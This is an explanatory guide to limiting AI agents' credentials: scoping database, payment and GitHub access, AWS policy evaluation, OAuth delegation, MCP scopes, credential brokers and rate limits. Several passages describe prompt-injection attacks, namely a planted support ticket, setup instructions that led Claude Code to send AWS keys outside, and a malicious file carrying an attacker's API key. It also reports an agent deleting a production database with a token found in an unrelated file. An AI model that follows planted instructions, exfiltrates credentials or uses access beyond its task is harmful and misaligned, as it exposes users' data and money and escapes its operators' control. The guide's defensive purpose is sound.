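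If somebody may already have stolen the credential, the team should revoke it at once rather than take either approach gradually, and accept that something may break. In one attack, a thief got into Cloudflare's customer-service data through Drift, an outside chat tool. Under a single incident command, Cloudflare disabled Drift, disconnected every other outside integration from the affected system and issued new secrets for all its services. Such an emergency also settles who is to blame for the disruption, because everyone understands why the tools have stopped working.

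But it doesn't guarantee a narrower scope. Railway's static tokens were just as broad after the October attack, and a hurried team can easily replace a stolen full-access token with another one.

The biggest risk with a gradual replacement is that nobody finishes it. The important programs move to new credentials, but the last few are difficult to move, so the old credential stays active with all its permissions. It helps to set a date for revoking it and to name a person who must approve any delay. npm missed its date by almost three weeks but still revoked the tokens.

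## How do you choose a credential's scope before connecting a tool?

When a team connects a new tool, no programs depend on its credential yet, so a scope that is too narrow causes an error in a test instead of an outage. But the team also has no log of past requests, so it has to work out the scope from the job it wants the agent to do.

1. List the agent's tasks, the operations each task needs and the resources those operations touch.
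2. Mark each operation as reading, writing, deleting or changing permissions. Plan separate credentials for development and production.
3. Find the smallest permission on the platform that covers each operation.
4. Write down everything that permission allows beyond the list.
5. Check what the agent could do with all its credentials together.
6. Use each credential to attempt operations it shouldn't permit, and make sure the platform refuses them.

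Suppose an online shop wants an agent to answer support tickets. The shop keeps its tickets and orders in a PostgreSQL database and takes payments through Stripe. Its staff record known bugs as issues in a private GitHub repository. The agent will read tickets, look up orders, reply to customers, issue refunds and check whether a reported fault is a known bug.

### Listing the operations

The team should list what the agent needs to do before opening the page that creates the credential, because that page will include many permissions the agent doesn't need. Microsoft recommends building roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket", rather than around teams. It also treats exporting data as a separate operation from reading it, so a support agent that needs to look up one order at a time shouldn't automatically be able to export them all.

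| Task | Kind of operation | Resource | A nearby operation to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Read | Number and text of open tickets | Reading the customer table |
| Look up an order | Read | Order number, items, status and payment reference | Changing or deleting an order |
| Answer a customer | Write | A reply to an existing ticket | Writing to any other address |
| Issue a refund | Write | A refund of an existing payment | Sending money to a bank account |
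| Check for a known bug | Read | Issues in one repository | Reading other private repositories |
| None | Delete | Nothing | Any deletion |
| None | Change permissions | Nothing | Creating a user or role |

The last column supplies the refusal tests. The table includes the two rows without a task so that barring the agent from deleting anything or changing permissions is a deliberate decision.

Changing permissions needs its own row because it can lead to any other operation. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* describes an employee, Zhang, who can't open files in Amazon's storage service but can create users who can. AWS points out that the administrator who let Zhang create users has in effect trusted him with the storage too.

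Platforms divide operations differently. Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS sorts actions into five classes, one of which is permissions management. Stripe has only Read and Write, and its Write permission includes deletion. If an agent needs to create a certain kind of record in Stripe, its key may also let it delete records of that kind.

### A database role limited to three views

In PostgreSQL, a role is an account that can hold permissions, and a view is a saved query that programs can read like a table. An administrator first creates three views in a schema (a named group of database objects) called `support`. `open_tickets` and `order_lookup` show only the columns in the list above, and `replies` accepts the agent's answers. The administrator then creates the role and gives it a password:

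```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support TO support_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON support.open_tickets, support.order_lookup TO support_agent;
GRANT INSERT (ticket_id, body) ON support.replies TO support_agent;
```

The role has no permission on the underlying tables. By default, a PostgreSQL view reads them with its owner's permissions, so the agent sees only the columns the view includes. The last line lets the agent supply a ticket number and some text, but no email address. A separate mail program looks up the address and sends the reply, so the agent's replies can go only to people who have opened a ticket.

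Two PostgreSQL defaults can give the role more access than these lines suggest. Roles belong to the whole server, and by default any role can connect to every database on it. If the test and live databases share a server, the same password works for both, so they should be on separate servers. By default, any role can also run newly created functions, some of which run with their owner's permissions. The agent could use such a function to act with the owner's permissions, as the user did with Hardy's compiler, so the administrator should revoke the default permission that lets every role run it.

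The team then logs in as `support_agent` and runs three commands that should fail:

```sql
SELECT * FROM public.customers;
-- permission denied for table customers

DELETE FROM support.order_lookup WHERE false;
-- permission denied for view order_lookup

CREATE ROLE helper;
-- permission denied to create role
```

The deletion test is safe even if someone has granted the permission by mistake, because `WHERE false` matches no rows. PostgreSQL still checks the permission when no rows match.

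The commands also have to fail because the role lacks permission. With a wrong password, the team couldn't log in and every command would fail, so it should first check that the role can read a ticket. If `order_lookup` combined two tables, PostgreSQL would normally refuse the deletion whatever the role's permissions, but with a different error message.

### A payment key for refunds

Every Stripe account comes with a secret key that can do anything in the account. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* recommends using a restricted key instead, especially for an agent. Whoever creates the key chooses None, Read or Write for each type of resource, and every permission on a new key starts at None. Duplicating an existing key is riskier because the copy starts with the original's permissions.

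Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists a permission for updating or cancelling a refund but none for creating one. Violet, a company that processes refunds through its customers' Stripe accounts, requires Write on charges for this, according to its *Stripe Scopes*. The team can therefore set charges to Write, leave everything else at None and confirm that a refund works in a Stripe sandbox, an isolated test environment.

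As well as issuing refunds, an agent with that permission can edit charges, cancel refunds and capture payments, which means collecting money already authorised on a customer's card. Because Write includes Read, the agent can also read every customer's charges. The permission doesn't limit the size or number of refunds, so that requires a separate cap.

Stripe separates testing from production well. Sandboxes have their own keys and their own data, and a sandbox key can't touch a real payment. The team runs one refusal test with each key:

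```
POST /v1/payouts   (sandbox key)   403: missing permission
GET  /v1/payouts   (live key)      403: missing permission
```

A payout sends money from the Stripe account to a bank account. The team can safely try to create one in the sandbox, where no money moves. The live key needs its own test because its permissions are set separately and could be set wrong. The team can test it without making a real payout by trying to list payouts. Any key that can write a resource can also read it, so a key that can't list payouts can't create them.

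Stripe's error message names the permission to add. That helps if the agent needs it, but AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against expanding an agent's permissions after an access error without checking whether the request was legitimate.

When a developer creates a key, Stripe also asks what it is for. If the developer chooses agent access, Stripe tags the key as an agent's and applies approval rules to it, according to Stripe's *API keys*. By default, a refund requested with a tagged key waits for a designated reviewer, as Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains. Stripe enforces this itself, so the agent can't avoid the review by calling the API directly. If the developer picks the wrong use for an agent's key, the key stays untagged and doesn't get these default rules.

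### A token for one repository

For the bug list, the team creates a fine-grained GitHub token, selects the one repository and grants permission to read issues. GitHub lets a team prepare a link that opens the token page with the name, permissions and expiry date filled in. The link can't select a repository, so the person creating the token still has to do that.

```
GET   issues in another private repository   404: Not Found
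POST  a new issue in the chosen repository   403: Resource not accessible by personal access token
```

The other repository has to be private, because every fine-grained token can read GitHub's public ones. GitHub also returns "Not Found" for a repository that doesn't exist, so the team should check the name with an account that has access. A developer reported the second message in *Using a Fine-Grained PAT for Self-Hosted Runner Registration*, when a token apparently lacked a permission.

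This token is fine for a trial, but it belongs to the person who created it and stops working if that person loses access to the repository. For long-lived integrations, GitHub recommends a GitHub App, which has its own identity.

### Recording the excess

All three credentials still allow more than the agent's tasks require. The team should record the extra access and the reason for it, so that later reviewers don't have to work it out again.

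| Credential | What it allows beyond the tasks | Why it remains | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database role | Reading every open ticket and every order, not just those of the customer the agent is helping | The permission covers the whole view | A service that returns one customer's records |
| Payment key | Refunding any payment, editing and capturing charges, reading all charges | One Stripe permission covers all of these | Stripe's approval rule for refunds, and a refund cap |
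| GitHub token | Reading every issue in the repository, and all public repositories | The permission covers all issues, and public access comes with every token | A separate list of bugs that customers may know about |

Some of this excess is harmless. Anyone can read a public repository, so there's little point in stopping the agent from reading it. But the payment key's access to all charges is more serious than it looks, as the check on combinations will show.

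### How AWS combines policies

The shop might also store ticket attachments on AWS, where several policies can apply to one request. An identity policy belongs to a user or role and grants permissions. A permissions boundary sets the most that identity policies can grant. A session policy narrows one temporary session, and an organisation policy, which AWS calls a service control policy, limits everyone in an account. Within one account, the usual result is

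allowed = (*I* ∩ *B* ∩ *S* ∩ *O*) − *D*,

where *I*, *B*, *S* and *O* are the sets of operations that the identity, boundary, session and organisation policies allow, and *D* is everything that any of them explicitly denies. If the boundary, session policy or organisation policy doesn't exist, it has no effect. Without an identity policy, the formula allows nothing.

Suppose the agent's identity policy allows five operations:

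| Operation | Identity | Boundary | Session | Organisation | Explicit denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an attachment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Overwrite an attachment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Delete an attachment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| Send an email | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Create a user | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Refused |

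The boundary, session and organisation policies can only take permissions away. In one of AWS's examples, a user called Shirley has a boundary that allows three services and an identity policy that allows only creating users. Creating users isn't part of any of those services, so Shirley can't do anything.

A boundary is useful for agents because it can limit the permissions an agent may ever have, unless its owner changes the policy. If a developer later gives the agent's role full access to everything, the boundary still applies. It gives no protection if the developer or the agent can edit it, so AWS's example also denies Zhang permission to change or remove boundaries.

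The formula has exceptions, and some of them give an agent more access than the formula suggests. A storage bucket or other resource can have a policy of its own. Within one account, AWS generally allows a request if either the identity policy or the resource's policy grants it, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. The effect on the other layers depends on whom the resource's policy names, as AWS (2025) explains in a draft for its European Sovereign Cloud:

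- If the policy names a user or one particular session of a role, AWS allows the operation even if the identity policy, boundary or session policy leaves it out.
- If it names the role itself, the boundary and session policy still apply.
- Organisation policies and explicit denials apply in both cases.

In the table, the agent can't delete attachments because the session policy doesn't mention deletion. If somebody adds a bucket policy that grants deletion to the agent's session, the agent can delete them. It still can't overwrite them, because a policy explicitly denies overwriting. A team that wants to rule out an operation should explicitly deny it instead of leaving it out of the session policy.

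In a more worrying example from AWS, a user's boundary doesn't mention Secrets Manager, the AWS service that stores passwords and keys, but the user can still read a secret if the secret's own policy allows it. An agent could obtain another credential this way.

These rules are complicated, so testing the agent's permissions is safer than working them out from the policies. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* describes a tool that shows which operations a set of policies would allow. The team should also use the agent's real role to attempt a few forbidden operations on a disposable resource. Requests from one AWS account to another need a separate test because they can follow different rules.

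### Permissions that are dangerous together

The support agent's credentials can expose customer data when combined, even though each seems reasonable on its own. Suppose an attacker opens a ticket that tells the agent to look up another customer's orders and include them in its reply. The agent has permission to read the ticket, read the orders and answer the sender. If the model follows the instruction, no permission check stops the attacker from getting the data.

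Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for such combinations. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, such as a person's approval. A new session starts with an empty context, so the agent no longer has the text it read before.

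Meta's rule builds on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication by adding actions that change state. That addition matters for the support agent, because an attacker who tricks it into issuing a refund gets money without needing to receive any data.

The support agent has all three properties. The shop can't remove A, since anyone can open a ticket.

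It could remove C by having the agent only draft replies and refunds for a person to check and send. This requires almost no new software and would suit a shop with 20 tickets a day. With 2,000 a day, the reviewers would probably start approving drafts without reading them.

Removing B takes more work. A small service could give the agent one ticket at a time, along with only the orders of the signed-in customer who opened it. The service would identify the customer by their login rather than the sender's email address, which an attacker can forge. The agent could then answer without supervision, because it would have no other customer's data to reveal.

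This only works if the agent doesn't also hold the original credentials. The database role can read every open ticket and order, and the payment key can read every customer's charges. If the shop restricts access to orders but leaves the agent with the key, an attacker can ask for charges instead. Stripe's approval rule wouldn't help, because it applies to refunds, not reads. The service therefore has to hold both credentials and make requests for the agent, which makes it a credential broker. Both credentials still need narrow scopes, since a bug in the service could expose everything they permit.

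The GitHub token has a similar problem. Issues in a private repository may name customers or describe unfixed security flaws. The agent should get a customer-facing list of known bugs, written by staff, instead of the token.

Refunds still need supervision under Meta's rule because the payment system is sensitive, even if the agent sees only one customer's data. A customer may also persuade the agent to issue a refund they aren't entitled to.

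### What the Rule of Two leaves out

Meta says that its rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS deletion, for example, apparently involved no attacker, so an agent that worked only with trusted text could have done the same. Meta's examples of permitted designs include a coding agent that changes production systems with little human review, provided that it reads only trusted sources. That restriction may be a reasonable defence against prompt injection, but the agent would still need a narrow scope and a way to undo its changes.

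Dividing the work between two agents doesn't necessarily help either. For example, if one agent summarizes tickets and another issues refunds based on the summaries, instructions planted in a ticket can reach the second agent through a summary. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviews of individual permissions miss such chains. In Parisel's model, one agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads. If the potential influence is large enough, Parisel counts the second agent's permissions as part of the first agent's reach. The theory comes with an illustrative example but is not a tested method. A team can still sketch a rough version by drawing an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output.

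Sources also disagree somewhat about whether an agent can have the three properties at different times. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet first and then switch permanently to internal systems, with communication turned off. Parkinson and colleagues' proposed scheme would block this, because it treats a session as keeping every property it has ever had. They propose this because text stays in an agent's context after the agent loses permission to read the source. Meta's version allows more useful work, but it depends on the switch blocking every route by which data could leave, including changes to any internal record that outsiders can see. The stricter rule is easier to enforce and is probably the better default for a team that isn't sure it has found every such route.

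### When the platform has no narrow scope

Sometimes the narrowest credential that works is still far too broad. For example, GitHub's fine-grained tokens don't let outside collaborators access an organisation's repositories, so they have to use a broad classic token. A team in this position can use a separate account or project, put a broker in front of the credential, give the agent a copy of the data, or not connect the tool.

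**A separate account or project** is usually the best of these, because the platform still checks every request. A GitHub token can't do more than its owner, so the team can create an account for the agent and give it read access to one of the organisation's repositories. A classic token from that account then can't change the company's code, even with the full `repo` scope. Like any GitHub account, the agent's account can still comment on public repositories, which counts as external communication under the Rule of Two.

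Keeping the production database in a separate project from the web services might have helped PocketOS, because a project token for managing the services' domains couldn't have deleted the database's volume. But the services need a password to use the database, and an agent with the project token may be able to read it from their settings. The agent could then delete the data through the database itself, unless the password belonged to a role without permission to delete data.

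**A credential broker** can hold the broad credential and make only the requests on an approved list. This protects the account only if the agent has no other way to get the credential, and somebody has to maintain the broker.

**A copy of the data** works when the agent only needs to read. The agent never touches the original, and the team can leave out sensitive columns. A copy refreshed every night is recent enough for a weekly sales report, but not for helping a customer who paid ten minutes ago. The copy can still leak, so it should contain only what the agent needs.

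**Not connecting the tool** is sometimes the least work. If the shop issues three refunds a week, somebody can make them by hand from the agent's notes in a few minutes, and nobody has to create, test and maintain a payment key. The team can connect the tool later if refunds become more frequent or the platform introduces narrower permissions.

### Making the narrow choice easy

All this is a lot of work for a developer who wants to try out a tool, so many will skip it unless the platform helps. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, added a shortcut in July. Its *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announces five ready-made sets of permissions: Read-Only, Inference (running a model), Write, CI/CD (automated building and deployment) and Full Access. The page summarises what each token can do, and users can still choose individual permissions.

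The names describe tasks, so a developer who needs to run a model can pick Inference without studying a list of permissions. Railway's "No workspace" option makes the choice harder because its name is misleading.

Each preset also has its own link. A tool's maker can put the right link in the installation instructions, and a developer who follows them arrives at a page with a narrow token already set up. The maker, who knows which permissions the tool needs, then chooses them once for all users, so each user doesn't have to guess.

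Presets can still grant too much access. A developer stuck on an error may well choose Full Access, which takes only one click. Presets are also general categories, so a Read-Only token may cover much more than the one dataset an agent needs. Hugging Face doesn't say how many people choose each preset or which one, if any, the page selects by default. Since most people keep whatever a platform gives them, that default may matter more than the other four options.

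## How should an agent receive and hold a credential?

The shop's support agent now has narrow credentials, but they limit what it can do only if it can't reach any others. If it runs on a laptop where a developer has logged in to AWS as an administrator, it can do whatever that administrator can do. The PocketOS agent did its damage with a token it found in an unrelated file.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step told Claude to read the file where Amazon's command-line program stores its keys and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences rely on what the user seems to want, and these instructions came from the user. Narrowing the scope of the agent's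 own credential wouldn't have helped either, because the keys belonged to the employee.

Attackers can also supply a credential. In another case Anthropic describes, a malicious file in a user's work folder contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent, Claude Cowork, could send requests only to approved sites, but these had to include Anthropic's API. The agent used the attacker's key to upload the user's files there. Anyone searching for stray credentials should therefore also check where the agent can send data.

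### Finding and removing stray credentials

A search for credentials is best run from inside the agent's environment, using the same operating-system account and shell, because it then shows what the agent can reach, which may be more than the team intended.

| Where to look | How to check | How to remove the access |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Search the home directory and every shared folder for keys, `.env` files and cloud settings | Run the agent in a container or virtual machine that contains only its work folder |
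| Environment variables | Run `env` | Start the agent with an empty environment and add only what it needs |
| Logged-in command-line tools | Run `gh auth status` and `aws sts get-caller-identity` | Keep their login files out of the agent's environment |
| SSH agent, a program that signs requests with the user's keys | Run `ssh-add -l` | Turn off forwarding to the agent's environment |
| Cloud metadata service | Ask it for credentials | Block the agent's access to it, or give the server a role with no permissions |

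The metadata service is easy to forget because it stores nothing on disk. IMDSv2, Amazon's safer version, doesn't stop an agent with a shell from getting credentials, because the agent can make both of the required requests.

Isolation products need checking too. Docker's sandboxes are isolated environments for coding agents. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, SSH agent forwarding is on by default, although newer sandbox configurations also have to request it. With forwarding, a program in the sandbox can't copy the user's private key, but it can request signatures made with that key, which is enough to push code as the user. A stored service secret also works in every sandbox unless the user restricts it to one.

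Docker also warns users who fetch secrets with a helper script to keep the script outside any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise an agent could edit the script, and the user's own machine would run the new version.

After removing the access, the team should repeat every check in the table. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) recommends planting a fake key that has no permissions and triggers an alert when someone uses it. An alert would show that the agent, or someone controlling it, is still finding credentials.

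### Acting as itself or for a user

An agent can have its own identity and permissions, or it can act for a user. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways of acting for a user: impersonation, where the receiving system can't tell the agent from the user, and delegation, where the token can name both.

| | Agent's own identity | Impersonation | Delegation |
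|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The log shows the agent but may not show who asked | The log shows the user, even for something the agent chose to do | The log can show both |
| Revocation | Blocking the agent stops it for everyone | Blocking the agent may also lock out the user | The team can block the agent, the user or this one grant |
| Permissions | The same for every user | Whatever the token allows of the user's permissions | Can require that both the user and the agent have permission |

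With delegation, the receiving system can allow only

allowed = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*,

where *U* is what the user may do, *A* is what the agent may do, and *T* is what the token allows for this task. Suppose an employee may read and delete orders, and the agent may read orders and payroll records. Together they can only read orders. If the system ignored *U*, any employee could read the payroll by asking the agent, which would make the agent a confused deputy. If it ignored *A*, a planted instruction could use the employee's permission to delete orders.

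A token that names both the agent and the user doesn't enforce this by itself. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, is drafting guidance for agents. Its July draft, *AI-Auth* (2026), puts the agent in a token's `client_id` field and the user in its `sub` field. It requires the receiving system to consider the user when deciding whether to grant access. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) published the draft as *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and by September an IETF working group had adopted and replaced it.

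Support for delegation is uneven. According to *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), existing standards don't define a consistent way to show who is acting for whom across different kinds of token. A team should therefore test the rule by signing in as a user who lacks a permission and asking the agent to do something that requires it.

In their March version, Kasselman and colleagues required each audit record to include the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the requested action and the decision. If 60 people use an agent, a log entry that reads only "support-agent deleted order 1042" doesn't show which of them the agent was acting for.

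Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and thinks the answer may be a mix of the two. Inheriting permissions seems better when a user is present. An agent that produces a nightly report has no user to act for, so it needs its own identity and a named person responsible for it.

### Getting a short-lived credential

Suppose employee 417 asks the support agent about an order. The shop can have the agent obtain a credential for this task instead of giving it a permanent password for the order system.

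1. The agent's program proves which program it is, using evidence from the platform it runs on.
2. It asks an issuer, which OAuth calls an authorization server, for access to a particular service on the employee's behalf.
3. The issuer checks whether its policy allows this agent to do this for this employee.
4. If so, it returns a signed token limited to one service, certain operations and a short time.
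5. The program attaches the token to its request, and the order system checks the signature and each of the limits.
6. The token expires, and the program has to go through the process again.

In simplified form, the token might contain:

```
client_id: support-agent
sub:       employee-417
aud:       order-system
scope:     orders:read
exp:       14:15
```

The `aud` (audience) field names the system that should accept the token, so the payment system would refuse this one. The order system would refuse a deletion because the token's scope doesn't allow it, and would refuse any request after 14:15, when the token expires.

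Step 1 relies on workload identity, which identifies a running program without a stored password. In the widely used SPIFFE standard, a separate component checks facts about the program and the machine it runs on, then issues a short-lived identity document. If the program proved its identity with a static key instead, that key would be one more secret for the agent to find.

This check only identifies the program, so an agent following planted instructions will pass as easily as one doing its job. Code that the agent writes and runs may also pass if it runs in the same environment as the program. The team should therefore keep the identity component where the agent's shell can't access it.

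AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents, with a session policy that covers the current task. A permissions boundary on the agent's role caps its permissions, even if somebody later broadens the role's own policies.

### Exchanging one token for another

A program that has a user's token may need a different token for another service. Under the token exchange standard, the program sends the user's token to the issuer, optionally with a token of its own, and requests a new token with a particular audience and scope. In the standard's example, a service exchanges a user's token for one that lasts a minute and works at a single backend service.

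Under the standard, a program that requests several scopes at several services is asking for every scope at every service. If an agent only needs to read orders and write refunds, a single request for read and write access at both the order and payment systems would also ask for permission to write orders and read payments. The agent should request two separate tokens instead.

The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one and leaves that to the issuer's policy. The issuer should check which program is requesting the exchange. Otherwise, as Jones and colleagues warn, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

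Exchanging a token normally leaves the original valid, and revoking the original doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. If an employee's account is compromised, blocking the account may leave the agent's tokens working until they expire. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes a system in which revocation would spread to those tokens immediately. Until a team has tested whether revoking the original token also revokes the new one with its own issuer, it should assume it has to revoke each token separately.

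### How MCP requests more access

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification's *Authorization* page, in the version dated 28 July 2026, makes authorisation optional but states that remote servers supporting it should use OAuth. The client, the program that connects the agent to a tool server, first sends a request without a token. The server rejects the request and should list the scopes the client needs, such as `files:read`.

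The client should then request only those scopes. If the server doesn't specify any, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, but if a careless developer puts every scope on it, a client that follows the rules will request them all.

The client must also specify which server the token is for. The server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass the client's token on to another service. For example, if a tool server needs to read the user's calendar, it must get a separate token for the calendar service. Without these rules, a malicious server could take a token it received and use it elsewhere.

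If the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server should return an `insufficient_scope` error that lists the scopes required. A client acting for a user should then ask for a new token, in what MCP calls step-up authorisation. The new request covers

*S*(new) = *S*(old) ∪ *S*(required).

The client includes the old scopes to keep the permissions it needs for other operations. But the process has no step for giving up a scope, so an agent's access tends to grow. An agent that needed `files:write` once in the morning may still have it in the afternoon, when it is reading text from strangers. A team can avoid this by using a separate connection for writing and closing it afterwards.

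A client that acts on its own behalf may request more access or give up. Giving up is probably the better default for an unattended agent, because somebody will then look at the refusal before the agent's access grows.

Some clients have made step-up difficult. In February, a Cursor user reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that they had to log out completely and grant consent again to get another scope. This is one report about an older version, but a developer with this problem might well request every scope at the start.

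The name "step-up" can also mislead. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that the process adds missing scopes but doesn't check that a person still approves. In its example, an agent calls a tool that deletes the production database, using an administrator scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token covers the operation, so MCP doesn't require the server to ask anyone for approval.

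These rules don't apply to a tool server that runs on the user's machine and communicates directly with the client. Under the specification, such servers should take credentials from their environment. If the server runs under the same account as the agent's shell, the agent may be able to read the credentials there.

### Keeping the secret in a broker

The IETF draft says that the language model must not have access to credentials. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agents, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an attacker could get them just by persuading Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials for custom tools to a separate store, and a proxy now fetches them and calls the tools.

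That proxy is a credential broker. In Docker's version, the sandbox contains only a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`. When the agent sends a request, a proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, adds the real key and forwards the request. NVIDIA has a similar broker for requests to AI models. It also removes any credential that the sandbox supplies, so an attacker couldn't substitute their own key in those requests.

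A broker like this stops the agent from revealing the key but not from using it. Docker's proxy chooses a credential by the service a request goes to, so a request to delete a file on GitHub gets the same token as a request to read one. Docker's documentation suggests using the token from the user's own GitHub command-line login. If that token can change every repository the user has, the agent can too.

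Anthropic argues that narrowing a token's scope isn't enough, because it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with limited access, and Claude keeps getting more capable. This is a good reason to hide the token from the agent, but narrowing it still matters because the agent can send requests through the proxy, and a more capable model may find more harmful ones to send.

A better broker checks each operation as well as the destination. The support agent's broker could show only the current customer's orders and refund only payments for those orders. It would refuse everything else, even though its own credentials allow much more.

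Hartman's proposal splits the broker into one part that decides whether to allow a request and another that handles the secrets, and neither does the other's job. The agent has to give a reason for each request, but the broker keeps it only for investigators and ignores it when deciding, since a manipulated agent could write a convincing one. The proposal is one person's draft and was due to expire in September.

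### Where the temporary token should go

Instead of forwarding every request, a broker can use its permanent credential to obtain a token that lasts seconds or minutes and give that token to the agent, which then calls the service directly. Hartman prefers this approach. It is faster and keeps the broker from becoming a bottleneck, but it works only if the service can issue short-lived tokens.

An agent can be given a token without breaking the rule that the model must not have access to credentials, as long as the program around the model holds the token and never puts it in the model's context or in the environment where the model's code runs. This doesn't work for a coding agent whose shell can read everything the program can, so a broker that makes the requests itself is safer there.

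Hartman would also tie each token to a private key, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it. That doesn't help if the thief can also read the key.

For services that accept only permanent credentials, Hartman describes a last resort in which the broker gives the agent the real key and revokes it after the task. If the revocation fails, the agent keeps a permanent key. A broker can also forward the agent's requests to these services, so the agent never gets the key.

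For Git, the version-control program, Anthropic adds each repository's token to the sandbox's Git settings when the sandbox starts, so the agent can push code without handling the token. Git normally stores a token in those settings as plain text, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it keeps the agent's code from reading it. A team that copies this design should check whether its agent's code can read the token.

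### What can go wrong with a broker

A broker collects credentials in one place, which makes it a valuable target. In March 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to releases of LiteLLM, a program that holds companies' keys for many AI providers. According to Hartman, the code took cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys from machines that ran those releases. The broker's own credentials should therefore be narrow too, with a separate one for each agent where possible.

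A broker that checks operations is also hard to build correctly, because it has to understand the request format of every service behind it, and a mistake can let a forbidden request through. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up well, while its own proxy failed in the case of the attacker's API key. When a platform already offers a narrow enough scope, a team should generally use that before writing its own checks.

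A service's replies can also leak secrets, for instance in an error message that repeats the request. Docker's proxy masks custom secrets it finds in replies, but Docker says the proxy can't catch every form a secret might take.

The agent must also have no way around the broker. Hartman recommends network rules that block direct connections to the services behind it, because a compromised agent won't use the broker unless it has to. If the broker fails, it should refuse all requests. That will stop people's work, and Hartman warns that under pressure they may build undocumented ways around the broker. Hartman proposes an emergency route that needs two people's approval and closes after 30 minutes, which is better than a permanent key kept just in case.

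### Giving a sub-agent less authority

When an agent gives part of its work to a sub-agent, the simplest approach is to share its own credentials. But if the parent agent can issue refunds, a sub-agent that only summarises tickets can then issue them too. Surapani and colleagues say that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next. The parent should request a new token for the sub-agent, limited to operations that the sub-agent needs and the parent's own token already allows.

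Transaction tokens, which the IETF draft recommends for calls within a service, can prevent a sub-agent from widening its access. Suppose the parent agent has a token that allows any refund and asks the issuer for a transaction token to refund $20 on order 1042. The issuer writes the order and amount into the token and signs it. If the sub-agent changes $20 to $200, the signature no longer matches, and the sub-agent can't create a new one without the issuer's key. It also can't use the token for another refund or as an ordinary access token.

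The refund service still has to compare the request with the token, because a service that checked the signature but ignored the amount would pay the $200. The draft also lets a program exchange a transaction token for an access token to another service, so the issuer has to make sure the exchange doesn't give the sub-agent more than the original transaction allowed.

The separation also fails if the sub-agent runs in the same environment as its parent and can read the parent's token. Even if it can't read the token, instructions planted in a ticket can reach the parent through the sub-agent's summary. Anthropic warns against trusting a sub-agent's report more than other tool results just because it came from inside the system.

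### What expiry doesn't solve

Short credential lifetimes protect well against theft and forgotten copies. If someone steals a 15-minute token at a random moment, it will work for another seven and a half minutes on average. A copy that turns up in an old log or backup will already have expired. The IETF draft describes short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation.

A short token lifetime is less reassuring when the agent itself is causing the harm. An agent with a 60-minute token may have most of an hour left when somebody notices, so the team still needs a way to revoke the token and stop the issuer from providing another. Revocation may not take effect at once, because services sometimes cache an earlier decision to accept a token.

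An agent that can get a new token whenever the old one expires effectively has permanent access. The issuer checks its policy each time, but that helps only if the policy has changed or the issuer can detect that something is wrong.

An agent can also do a lot of damage within one token's lifetime. At ten requests a second, it can send 9,000 requests in 15 minutes, or 3,000 in five, and deleting a database may take only one. If the support agent's payment key lasted 15 minutes instead of years, the agent could still refund thousands of orders before the key expired. To prevent that, the payment system would need to limit the refunds themselves.

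## How do you cap the damage from actions the agent is allowed to take?

The shop's support agent needs permission to issue refunds, so limiting its scope can't stop it from issuing too many. Resource limits cap the number and rate of an agent's operations, the size of each one and their total cost.

The receiving system should count requests where it can, because the agent's own program would miss any refunds requested by a thief with the payment key. Otherwise, a credential broker that the agent can't bypass should count them.

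### Which limits to set, and where

| Limit | Example for the support agent | Where to enforce it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request rate | 60 requests a minute | The service's API, or the broker | One request that does a lot of damage |
| Rows returned | 20 orders per query | The broker, or a database function | Many small queries |
| Rows changed | 5 rows per command | A trigger (a check the database runs on each change) | Many small commands |
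| Query time | 5 seconds | The database, with the broker setting the value | Harmful queries that run quickly |
| Computing quota | Two small servers | The cloud account's quotas and organisation policy | Services the quota doesn't cover |
| Concurrency | Three database connections | The database role | One connection that works fast |
| Spending | $20 a day on AI models | The AI provider, or a gateway in front of it | Charges that arrive before the total updates |
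| Outgoing messages | 200 replies a day, three per ticket | The mail program | One message that discloses a secret |

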